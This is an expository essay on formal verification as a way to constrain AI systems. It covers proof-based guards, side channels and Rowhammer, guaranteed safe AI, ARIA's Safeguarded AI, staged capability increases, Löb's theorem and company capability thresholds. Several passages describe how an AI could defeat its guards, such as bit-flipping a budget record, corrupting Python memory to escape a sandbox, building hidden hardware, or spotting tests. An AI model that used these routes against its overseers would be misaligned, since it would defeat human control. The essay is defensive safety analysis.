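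In the project where agents tried to get round weak checks, supervising the agents cost an estimated 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand. The agents wrote and verified cryptographic software in a language designed for proof, and an automatic prover confirmed 49,280 separate statements about it. The prover missed some faults, which people found by testing the software against known answers or rereading the specifications.

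When proofs are easy to produce, the specification becomes the hardest part, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec*, drawing on their work at a verification company. People can ask an AI system to write the specification too. Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, describes a system that analyzes a program, writes a specification of what it should do and proves theorems about it with almost no human work. It has produced over 1,200 theorems about three programs and found real faults in the software that flies a drone. This works well for finding faults, because a person can check whether each one is real. It is a weaker basis for a safety guarantee, because the proof shows only that the program meets the specification the AI system wrote. Someone who relied on the theorems about the drone software would have to read them and decide whether they ruled out the accidents that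 matter.

Omohundro's four constraints are fairly well suited to formal proof. They are short enough for people to write and read, and they stay the same when the software changes, so most of the work they need is work that AI has made easy.

### The vulnerability of present software

Omohundro's evidence that AI systems would find weaknesses to exploit came mostly from accidents, which he listed in *Today's infrastructure is vulnerable* (2013). Besides the Ariane rocket and the 2003 blackout, he cited a Panamanian hospital that gave 28 cancer patients too much radiation in 2000 because software miscalculated their doses. At least eight of them died from it. He also predicted that autonomous systems could find more sophisticated weaknesses than human attackers do.

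AI systems have now deliberately searched for such weaknesses. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that, while trying to prove the 123 libraries safe, Claude found hundreds of faults that fuzz tests had missed. One fault, in a common library for reading structured text, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them. These libraries were already among the more heavily tested open-source software, so less tested programs are probably worse.

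In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) describe a similar search of the program that runs almost all Python code. Their agents translated its functions into Lean line by line, including the way its numbers wrap around, and tried to prove that each one behaved correctly. After covering 16 per cent of the program, they had filed 418 bug reports. Most of the faults were small, but about 55 could crash the program or corrupt its memory.

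Proofs that a program won't crash don't cover another large group of faults, in which the program runs smoothly but breaks a rule its developers never wrote down, such as by letting one customer read another's files. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that automated tools rarely detect these faults, because nothing visibly fails. Anthropic's researchers compared four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best.

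These results strongly support Omohundro's claim that ordinary software contains many weaknesses that a machine can find. They don't show that an AI system would look for those weaknesses unprompted, since people ordered all of these searches. The verified code in lean-zip survived an attack of this kind. The searches also help defenders, who can fix a fault once they know about it, but the advantage goes to whoever acts first, and many owners are slow to update their software.

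The CPython faults are particularly relevant to limited systems because many AI agents write and run Python as part of their work, inside an environment meant to restrict what the code can do. In other settings, an attacker normally has to be able to run Python code on a machine before using one of these faults, and someone who can do that often doesn't need the fault. If the agent's environment relies on Python itself to enforce a limit, an agent that can corrupt Python's memory may be able to get past it. A proof that the guard's source code checks every request would then not hold for the guard as it runs on the machine.

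## Guarantees against adversaries, in the physical world and for learned models

The proof that the budget guard's total never exceeds 100 dollars holds whatever requests an agent makes. But it applies to a mathematical description of the guard, and the real guard runs on a chip that takes time to perform each step, gives off heat and occasionally produces wrong results. Omohundro warned in 2013 that "theorems are only as good as the models they are based on", and that a system with a motive to break its constraints would look for errors in those models.

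### What the model leaves out

Cloud companies often run several virtual machines on one physical computer, and each behaves like a separate computer for the customer who rents it. Omohundro cites an experiment in which researchers used one virtual machine to work out a secret decryption key inside another. The two machines shared a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used instructions. The researchers could tell from traces of activity in the cache which instructions the other machine had run, and those instructions depended on the key.

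Engineers call a leak of this kind a side channel. Suppose a program compares an eight-letter password with the correct one letter by letter, and stops at the first mismatch. There are $26^8$ possible passwords, or about 209 billion. But the program takes slightly longer when the first letter is right, so someone who can time it precisely can find that letter in at most 26 tries. They can find the other letters the same way, which takes at most 208 tries for the whole password. A proof that the program accepts only the correct password would still be valid, because the model used in the proof doesn't include running time.

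In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads the same memory cells to flip bits in neighbouring cells. Each cell stores its bit as a small electric charge, which the repeated reads nearby can disturb. According to Omohundro, the problem has got worse as manufacturers have packed the cells more closely, and attackers are winning against defenders.

The budget guard would be vulnerable to this. If the agent has spent 90 dollars, the guard stores the total in binary as 01011010. Flipping the bit that stands for 64 changes the total to 26, so the guard permits another 74 dollars of purchases and the agent spends 164 in all. Each step of the proof is still correct, but it depends on the assumption that only the guard can change the total.

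Someone can also make a machine differ from its model during manufacturing. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack that adds a hidden capacitor to a chip. A rarely used instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. A proof about the chip's design can't rule this out, since the capacitor isn't in the design.

Errors like these matter much more when an adversary is searching for them. Suppose a model is wrong about one in a billion of the situations a machine could meet. A machine that meets a million situations at random has about a 0.1 per cent chance of meeting one that the model gets wrong. An adversary that knows of such a situation and can steer the machine into it will trigger the error every time. Adversaries can also influence things that engineers treat as fixed or random. For example, Omohundro notes that an engineer's formulas for steel beams no longer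 apply if someone has tampered with the manufacture of the steel.

Proofs have nevertheless helped against real attackers. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), a plan for a British research programme, cites a project by the American defence research agency DARPA in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

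### A proof and a reason to comply

Because of these gaps, Omohundro wanted both an external proof that a system can't break its constraints and a utility function that makes it prefer not to.

Without the proof, a system that tries to obey its constraints might still fail to find actions that do. An agent trying to stay within its budget could sign a contract with fees it didn't foresee. The system may also understand the constraint differently from its designers. Suppose they give the chess robot a strong aversion to spending more than 100 dollars, but its concept of spending covers only payments from its own account. It could run up a bill in its owners' name without breaking the rule as it understands it. If the aversion is to a recorded total above 100, the robot can satisfy it by flipping a bit in the record. An external proof uses the engineers' definitions, so it doesn't depend on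 how the robot understands the rule.

Even if a robot has no motive to get around its guard, the proof protects people only as far as the engineers' model of the guard is accurate. A robot that would win more games with more money has a reason to look for errors in that model.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the model contains an error the robot could exploit, and a 5 per cent chance that the robot's goals give it a reason to exploit it. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.5 per cent. But they may have a common cause, which would make the chance of both higher. For example, engineers who forget about credit when they write the guard's rules will probably also forget about it when they train the robot not to overspend.

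Proof was attractive partly because nobody needed to know the system's goals, and this plan loses that advantage. But the goals don't have to agree fully with human values. The robot only has to lose more by trying to break its limits than it would gain by breaking them. The same goals may no longer be enough once the robot can find flaws more quickly.

### Bounds on probability

Omohundro distinguishes between digital systems, which engineers can constrain exactly, and physical ones, which they can constrain only with some probability. A cosmic ray, for example, can flip a bit in the memory of a perfectly designed computer. The most anyone can prove about a physical machine is that the chance of a bad outcome is below some small number.

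Engineers can make that number smaller by duplicating parts. Early computers used vacuum tubes, which failed often, so the designers of the Univac I gave it two arithmetic units that did every calculation separately. If the results differed, the machine reported an error. With three units, a machine can also carry on after a fault by taking the majority's answer. Suppose each unit is wrong with probability $p = 0.001$, and the faults are independent. The majority can be wrong only if at least two units are, which has probability

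$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3 \approx 0.000003.$$

Two extra units have reduced the error rate from one in a thousand to about three in a million.

Now suppose a power fault also has a one in 10,000 chance of corrupting all three units at once. The overall error rate rises to about 103 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the shared fault. Using five units instead of three would make independent errors extremely rare, but the overall rate would still be about 100 in a million. An adversary deliberately looks for shared faults. Three identical chips have the same weaknesses, so an attack that works on one will probably work on all three.

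Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining parts that work differently, such as a camera, a radar and a laser scanner on a self-driving car, or several AI models that screen the same input for malicious content. This helps only to the extent that the parts fail for different reasons. Fog can hide a pedestrian from both the camera and the laser scanner, and models trained on much the same text may all miss the same disguised request.

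Omohundro thought in 2013 that ordinary computer hardware was probably already reliable enough for high confidence in purely computational systems. He expected that confidence to be considerably harder to achieve for systems that act in the physical world.

### Provably compliant hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro propose to extend proof from software to the machines that run it. They call hardware provably compliant if a "provable contract" governs it, meaning that secure circuits check each action against a formal rule before the hardware carries it out. A processor in a data centre would run only programs that came with a proof of their safety. A drone would take off, or a DNA synthesis machine would operate, only if the request met the terms of its contract. Further contracts would govern changes to these rules, for example by requiring a vote.

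An attacker who can't get past such a check might open the device and remove the check. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want sensors that detect tampering through changes in temperature, pressure, radiation or electric fields. If the sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its cryptographic keys and becomes useless to the attacker. Apple and Intel already build protected key storage into their chips. Tegmark and Omohundro also want a proof that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack, and they list finding one as a problem for future research. They warn that an attacker could set off the sensors on purpose to disable the device.

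Their most controversial proposal is to use neural networks to discover useful methods, have AI systems rewrite those methods as ordinary programs with proofs, and deploy only the programs. They propose this because they consider the inner workings of neural networks too messy to verify easily. They argue that the resulting systems need not be slower or less capable. Neural networks are good at learning because a small change to a network's numbers makes a small change in its output, so training can improve it gradually. Once training is over, they think, an ordinary program could do the same work as efficiently.

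This requires researchers to extract the method from the network, which they still can't do for most of a large model. It also isn't clear that everything a language model has learned could fit into a program that people or proof tools could manage. A network that can generate text on any subject may have no short description, whereas the rule learned by a network that controls a pump may fit on a page.

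Tegmark and Omohundro claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed safety. They support this with Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it.

A safety property can hold for a real machine even if nobody has proved it. If no proof exists, some situation that fits the axioms violates the property, but the machine may never be in that situation. For example, if the axioms don't mention that a robot's plug is behind a locked steel door, nobody can prove from them that the robot can't reach the plug, even though it can't. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find. The theorem does show that engineers who want to rely on a safety property should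 state the assumptions that make it true.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and their colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, describe a broader family of methods they call guaranteed safe AI. Each method has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible.

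One of their examples is a self-driving car. In a simplified version, a neural network drives the car, and a small program overrides it when necessary. The world model contains these assumptions:

- the sensors detect every person at a distance of 20 metres, and nobody first appears closer than that;
- the program starts braking half a second later, and the brakes reduce the car's speed by at least 6 metres per second every second;
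- people may move in any direction, at up to 2 metres per second.

The specification is that the car never touches anyone while it is moving. The verifier has to work out how far the car and a person could move towards each other before the car stops. At a speed of $v$ metres per second, the car travels at most $v/2 + v^2/12$ metres and takes at most $1/2 + v/6$ seconds to stop. In that time a person can cover $1 + v/3$ metres. The specification therefore holds if

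$$\frac{v^2}{12}+\frac{5v}{6}+1 < 20.$$

The left side is about 17.7 at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour) and smaller at lower speeds, so the car is safe at any speed up to 10 metres per second. The proof doesn't require anyone to understand the neural network, which can choose the route and the speed as long as the program enforces the limit and the braking rule. It also doesn't require a theory of how pedestrians behave, because it allows for anything they might do at up to 2 metres per second. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend representing people this way, since their behaviour is too complicated to predict accurately with a model that anyone could understand.

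The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. If a person steps out from behind a van 5 metres ahead, the car is guaranteed to stop in time only if it is going slower than about 3.5 metres per second. The engineers could impose that limit beside every parked van, but few people would want to ride in such a slow car. On ice, where the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second, it would need 55 metres to stop from 10 metres per second.

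Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring whether the assumptions still hold and handing control to a simpler backup system when they don't. Switching off a moving car is unsafe, so the backup has to bring it to a halt. The monitor must also give the backup enough time to act, which it can't do if it detects ice only when the car brakes for a pedestrian.

Sensors aren't perfect, so a realistic guarantee has to include the chance of error. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a system with a valid proof stays safe for $n$ steps with probability at least

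$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

Suppose the sensors miss one person in 10,000 and the car meets 1,000 people a year. The rule then guarantees only about a 90 per cent chance of a year without a miss. A second set of sensors with independent errors would reduce the chance of a miss to one in 100 million for each person, and to about one in 100,000 for the year. But these figures come from measurement, not proof, and may become wrong if the weather changes or someone learns to fool the sensors.

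Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each of the three parts by how much safety they could provide. Their scale for specifications runs from no specification to one that covers everything humans might want in every situation. The car's specification is closer to the beginning, among narrow properties that people can write by hand. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would be much harder to write, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next.

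### Verifying neural networks and agents

The overriding program protects pedestrians without any proof about the neural network. In other cases, engineers need to prove something about the network itself. Suppose a network controls the heating of a chemical tank that must stay within 10 degrees of its target temperature. An engineer might show that if the error is $x$ degrees, where $x$ is at most 10, the next error is at most $0.8x+1$. The next error is therefore never more than 9 degrees, so the temperature stays in the safe range indefinitely.

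The safe range acts as a certificate, a mathematical object that may be hard to find but is much easier to check. Ammann expects AI systems to find certificates for machines too complicated for people to analyse, and a small, trusted program to check them. To check the safe range, the program must determine what the network could do at each of the infinitely many temperatures within it.

Many neural networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If we know which units do which, the network reduces to simple arithmetic. But 50 units can form up to $2^{50}$ patterns, or about a million billion, so verification tools usually calculate limits on the output instead of examining every pattern.

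Omohundro gives an example of how such limits can be too loose. Suppose $x$ is between 0 and 1, and a tool computes limits on $x-x$. If it treats the two occurrences of $x$ as unrelated, it gets limits of −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. In a network with many layers, these errors can accumulate until the limits are useless. The tool can get tighter limits by dividing the range of $x$ into smaller pieces. Dividing it in half shrinks the limits to −0.5 and 0.5. With many inputs this soon becomes impractical, since halving the range of each of 100 inputs produces $2^{100}$ pieces.

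Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest round, which again compared the tools' speed and how well they handle larger problems.

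The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to what these tools can prove. As early as 2022 the competition included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but the properties to prove concerned small changes to the pixels of particular pictures. Large language models can have more than a thousand times as many weights. They also raise a problem that better tools can't solve, because nobody has a formula that defines a harmful answer the way 10 degrees defines "too far from the target". Omohundro doubted that trying to bound such models' behaviour directly would be fruitful. He would instead require the model to produce a simple program or plan for the task, with a proof that the program or plan is safe.

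*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies published between 2022 and 2026, reviews progress on this approach for agents built on language models. According to the survey, only run-time monitoring, which checks actions as the agent takes them, has a demonstrated record in commercial use. Its guarantees cover only one or a few steps at a time. In one of the studies, blocking most of the unsafe actions did not reliably lead to the agent completing its task safely.

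A travel-booking agent with a budget guard could cancel a customer's flight, which the guard permits, and then try to book a more expensive one, which the guard refuses. The customer would have no flight, even though the agent stayed within its budget at every step. To prevent this, the guard would have to check the whole plan before the agent cancels anything.

The survey also found that when software translates ordinary language into formal specifications, the results usually follow the rules of the formal language but often don't mean what the person meant. A proof based on a mistranslation gives false assurance.

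### ARIA's change of plan

The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and designed by David Dalrymple. It began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could control systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals.

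In November 2025 ARIA dropped a planned phase that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who succeeded him as director, reports that the £18 million set aside for the phase went to tools for modelling and proof.

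ARIA later also cancelled the next phase of its work on physical applications, though existing projects could finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which proved wrong. A gatekeeper is of little use if anyone can run a powerful model without one. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now focuses first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send data over the public internet.

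ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the lack of international agreement, which does not show that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. For now, though, the best-funded attempt to constrain AI systems with proofs has become mainly an attempt to protect other software from them. ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists active research on certifying AI agents that act in the world.

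### Whether engineers can model the world well enough

In 2024 a critic published a detailed reply to the 2023 and 2024 papers. The critic accepted that proofs about software are useful but expected no strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near future. Omohundro agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions.

The critic began with the difference between a program and the physical process it controls. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified software for the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They showed that software errors wouldn't cause a failure, but not that the spacecraft would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Eliminating all of the software risk through proof would therefore reduce a mission's chance of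 failure from 50 per cent to 40 per cent.

The critic thought an adequate model of living things was far out of reach. To predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person, one would have to simulate the person's body. A human body has around 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Simulating a body would also require accurate data to start from. Scientists who mapped a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain at the same level of detail would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

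Omohundro replied that one can prove limits on what a system does without simulating it. His example was a weight on a spring, whose total energy stays constant if there is no friction. Suppose a one-kilogram weight hangs on a spring with a stiffness of 4 newtons per metre, and someone pulls it half a metre from its resting point and lets go. Its energy is then

$$\tfrac12 \times 4 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5 \text{ joules}.$$

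It can therefore never move more than half a metre from the resting point or faster than one metre per second. The braking proof for the car works similarly, since it bounds where a pedestrian could be without predicting where the pedestrian will go.

One reader doubted that such a neat guarantee exists for a neural network the size of a brain. Omohundro accepted that the behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail, but thought engineers could still keep it within limits. He is right about limits on a system's resources or movements. Limits on its effects on people are much harder to prove, because there is no conserved quantity we can use to calculate how far a conversation can change someone's mind.

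Omohundro also argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday phenomena, which fails only in extreme conditions such as near black holes. Other readers answered that nobody can use that theory to work out most things engineers need to know, so engineers rely on measurements and approximations. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly conceded in their 2024 paper that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't tell us whether a molecule is poisonous, since that also depends on facts about human cells.

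Omohundro's main reply to the critic's question of whether anyone can specify harm was to propose proving something easier. A DNA synthesis machine would make only sequences with a digital signature from an authority that had judged them safe, so it wouldn't have to work out whether a sequence is dangerous. Committees already approve work in high-security laboratories in much the same way. Engineers can state this rule and prove that the machine follows it, but that gives up the stronger guarantee that the sequences are harmless, and the people who sign them could make mistakes or take bribes.

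No similar rule is available for misinformation, another of the critic's examples. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context, and the company that runs a chatbot can't know where its answers will end up.

Another reader raised a problem that arises even without biology or human behaviour. Proving that a program resists attack requires a model of that program, but proving that it will never harm other programs requires a model of every program it might contact, including their undiscovered faults. For example, a series of ordinary messages might crash a distant database. Omohundro's approach is to secure the database instead, and ARIA is now also trying to do this through its programme. This will work only for systems that their owners replace, and he expected most owners to wait until after large attacks.

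The two sides also disagreed about how much AI would help. The critic expected it to help find proofs but to be much less help in building models and writing specifications. Omohundro expected AI systems to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, and thought this would make verified software cheap. He was right about the proofs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a formal-methods specialist's account of working with a group of AI agents, concludes that verification is now economical and even essential to working productively at the speed of AI. The survey's finding about faulty translations suggests that the critic was right about specifications.

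The critic's last objection was that it is hard to check whether a proof applies to a particular machine. A buyer can check a proof about a design in seconds, but can't easily confirm that the chips inside the machine match that design. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't even see the machine. The critic concluded that relying on such proofs would require constant physical inspection, which AI companies would be unlikely to allow.

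Tegmark and Omohundro would rely on tamper detection, trustworthy sensors and controlled manufacturing to connect the proof to the machine. But each of these is also a physical system that somebody has to check. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats the match between the verified model and the implemented system as one of the main tests of formal evidence. Ammann still says that further work is needed on how to show outsiders that a proof is about the right system, so this objection had no general answer in 2026.

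Even perfect hardware would constrain only the AI systems that run on it. A reader of the exchange pointed out that a hostile system could build its own equipment, hidden underground or in space. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. His long-term designs require every AI system to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the risk would be highest in the years before that infrastructure exists.

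## Raising capability in stages

People would probably need powerful AI systems to build the secure infrastructure that Omohundro wants, but they can't yet trust such systems. Omohundro compared the problem to building a stone arch, which is stable when finished but falls down when half-built. Ancient builders therefore laid the stones on a wooden form and removed the form once the arch could stand.

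In Safe-AI Scaffolding, limited systems correspond to the wooden form. Engineers build a restricted system and prove that it stays within its limits. They then use it to help design a less restricted successor and look for a proof that this one is safe too. If they find one, they build the successor and repeat the process. Omohundro also wanted the early systems to model human values and forms of government, since the limits on later systems would have to refer to them.

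### What changes at each stage

Omohundro's outline doesn't fix the number of stages or their order. One possible sequence starts with a system that only searches for proofs:

| System | What engineers prove | What they have relaxed | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-finder on one offline computer | It uses only that computer and sends its output only to a proof checker | Nothing yet | Whether it finds useful proofs, including faults in its own guard |
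| Proof-finder in a locked data centre | Its total use of 100 computers stays under a cap, and one switch stops them all | The hardware limit | Whether the guard copes with many requests at once |
| System that buys parts and runs laboratory machines | It stays within a budget and sends the machines only signed instructions | The ban on acting outside the computer | How much harm it can do without breaking a rule |
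| System that redesigns its own program | Every new version keeps the remaining limits | The ban on self-improvement | Whether the proofs survive repeated changes |

The proof at each stage depends on a model of the machine, and running the system tests that model. If the data-centre system finds a way to make two computers each spend the last of the budget, engineers can correct the model before they let the system buy anything.

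The specifications get harder to write as the limits loosen. Omohundro acknowledged in 2015 that safety is simpler to specify for highly constrained early systems than for systems that engage directly with the world, and he left the harder cases for later. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specifications, with AI systems helping them include everything they care about. A builder can tell when to remove the form from an arch because the arch only has to hold up its own weight, but engineers have no equally clear test of whether a description of human values is complete enough for them to remove the last simple limits.

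### How confidence compounds

A plan with many stages has many chances to fail. Suppose each stage is safe with probability $p$, and failures at different stages are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ stages safely is $p^n$. With 20 stages at 99 per cent each, this is

$$0.99^{20}\approx 0.82.$$

To be 99 per cent confident of the whole sequence, engineers need

$$p = 0.99^{1/20}\approx 0.9995,$$

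or about 99.95 per cent at each stage. The acceptable risk per stage falls from one in 100 to about one in 2,000.

Using fewer stages doesn't necessarily help, because each stage then has to relax the system's limits further. Ten stages with a 2 per cent risk each also give about an 82 per cent chance of getting through them all without a failure. Splitting a large stage in two makes the plan safer only if each half carries less than half the risk. That could well be true if engineers learn something from the first half that they can use in the second.

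The stages may also rely on the same assumptions, for example that the proof checker is sound, in which case their failures aren't independent.

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the proof checker has an error that some system in the sequence will exploit, and that each of 20 stages also has an independent 0.05 per cent risk of failure. The chance of success is then about 0.98 × 0.99, or 97 per cent. Even if engineers eliminated all the independent risks, they couldn't get above 98 per cent without improving the checker.

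Shared flaws can lower the total risk. If the 1 per cent risk at each stage came from a single flaw that would ruin every stage or none, the chance of getting through all 20 would be 99 per cent, compared with 82 per cent if the failures were independent. However the failures are related, a 1 per cent risk at each of 20 stages implies an overall chance of success between 80 and 99 per cent.

A shared flaw is dangerous mainly because it can stay hidden until a system is capable enough to use it. Suppose engineers think there is a 5 per cent chance that the checker has a flaw, and that any early system would have a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. After ten stages without an incident, the chance that there is a flaw falls to

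$$\frac{0.05\times0.9^{10}}{0.95+0.05\times0.9^{10}}\approx 0.018.$$

But if the early systems were too weak to find the flaw, the chance that it exists is still 5 per cent after ten stages without incident. The eleventh system may be the first that can exploit it. Engineers therefore learn more from a stage if they have the system, or a separate one of similar ability, search hard for flaws before they relax any restrictions.

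### Trusting a successor

Another difficulty arises if the systems themselves must decide whether to trust their successors. Let $T$ be a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$". Suppose a system acts only if it can prove in $T$ that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule but is much better at finding proofs.

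The system can't go through the successor's future actions one by one, because it doesn't know what they will be. It needs a general argument: the successor will take an action only if $T$ proves the action safe, so the action will be safe. If $S$ means "this action is safe", the argument needs the step

$$\Box S \rightarrow S.$$

The step assumes only that whatever $T$ proves is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if $T$ proves $\Box P\rightarrow P$ for some statement $P$, then $T$ already proves $P$. The system can therefore take this step only for actions that $T$ already proves safe, so it can't approve the successor's proofs in general. If $T$ proved $\Box P\rightarrow P$ for every statement $P$, including $0=1$, then by Löb's theorem $T$ would prove $0=1$.

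The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to "if $T$ proves $L$, then $P$". Such a sentence can be constructed with a technique of Kurt Gödel's. Suppose that $T$ proves $\Box P\rightarrow P$.

1. If $T$ proves $L$, then it proves $\Box L\rightarrow P$, because the two are equivalent.
2. If $T$ proves $L$, then it also proves $\Box L$, because anyone can check the proof of $L$ by fixed rules.
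3. So if $T$ proves $L$, it proves $P$. One can carry out this reasoning inside $T$, which gives $\Box L\rightarrow\Box P$.
4. Combining this with $\Box P\rightarrow P$ gives $\Box L\rightarrow P$, which is equivalent to $L$. So $T$ proves $L$.
5. By step 3, $T$ proves $P$.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the resulting problem for self-modifying AI in 2013. One way around it is to give each system stronger axioms than its successor. Let $T_0$ be $T$, and let each $T_{k+1}$ add to $T_k$ the assumption that whatever $T_k$ proves is true. A system that reasons with $T_{20}$ can then trust one that reasons with $T_{19}$, and so on down to $T_0$. This might be acceptable in a plan with 20 stages, but not for a system that rewrites itself thousands of times, because each version would have weaker axioms than the last and the chain would eventually end.

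Another approach replaces proof with probability. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They study when a property "tiles", meaning that an agent with the property has no motive to change it. In their simplest theorem, an agent chooses a complete policy in advance, with a response to everything it might observe. For every policy in which the agent modifies itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the modification. If utility depends only on behaviour, the two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

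But an agent that has already chosen every response doesn't need to trust a successor it can't predict. A second theorem covers agents that choose one response at a time, but it requires a stronger assumption, which fails in the following example. An agent presses a red or green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other choice will be red with probability $q$, pressing red is worth $5q$ and pressing green is worth $10(1-q)$, so it presses red whenever $q$ is above 2/3. It could then do better by rewriting itself to press green.

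The second theorem assumes that the agent never falls into traps like this. Demski and colleagues call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" and think such theorems are far from providing practical guidance. Even a complete theorem would show only that a property lasts, and a chess robot whose only goal was winning might keep that goal through every redesign.

Engineers can avoid part of the problem with a fixed external checker. They decide for themselves to trust $T$, write a small program that checks proofs in $T$, and use it at every stage. The current system searches for a proof that its successor's guard never lets spending exceed the budget. The proof is about one particular program and doesn't assume that everything $T$ proves is true. As with proof-carrying code, the engineers don't need to trust the system that found the proof.

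The successor then sends its own proofs to the same checker. The engineers still believe that $T$ proves only true statements, and they can't prove this in $T$, but no system in the sequence has to prove it. The difficulty returns if a system is to replace the checker with one that uses stronger axioms, or must act where nobody can write down what counts as safe. Someone then has to trust the system's reasoning. Because every stage uses the same checker, a flaw in it could also affect all of them.

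### Capability thresholds at AI companies

The main AI companies already raise capability in stages, but they rely on tests and written arguments rather than the proofs Omohundro wanted. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. One is the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A developer whose model can do this should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough.

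The threshold closest to Omohundro's plan concerns AI systems that help to build their successors. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI research by AI systems plausibly doubles the rate of progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if computing power and efficiency together normally improve ninefold in a year, they would instead improve 81-fold.

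The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two capability levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI required safeguards before release at the "High" level and during development at "Critical". Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework set "critical capability levels" for similar dangers, including models that greatly speed up AI research.

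It can be hard to tell when a company has reached a threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for AI research. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that it didn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already examined Anthropic's July models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it by early November.

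Outsiders can't settle the question, because much of the evidence is secret. Anthropic gave METR extensive access, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. By contrast, anyone who runs a proof checker on the same proof gets the same result.

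These methods also can't support a figure like 99.95 per cent. As with the shutdown tests, $n$ clean trials rule out only failure rates above about $3/n$, so showing that the risk is below 0.05 per cent takes about 6,000 trials without a failure. But that limit applies to a whole stage, and nobody can run a stage 6,000 times. Suppose a stage includes a million sessions, and a disaster in any one of them counts as a failure. The risk per session must then be below about one in two billion, which would take about six billion clean sessions to show. Even those would be weak evidence if the model detected that they were tests.

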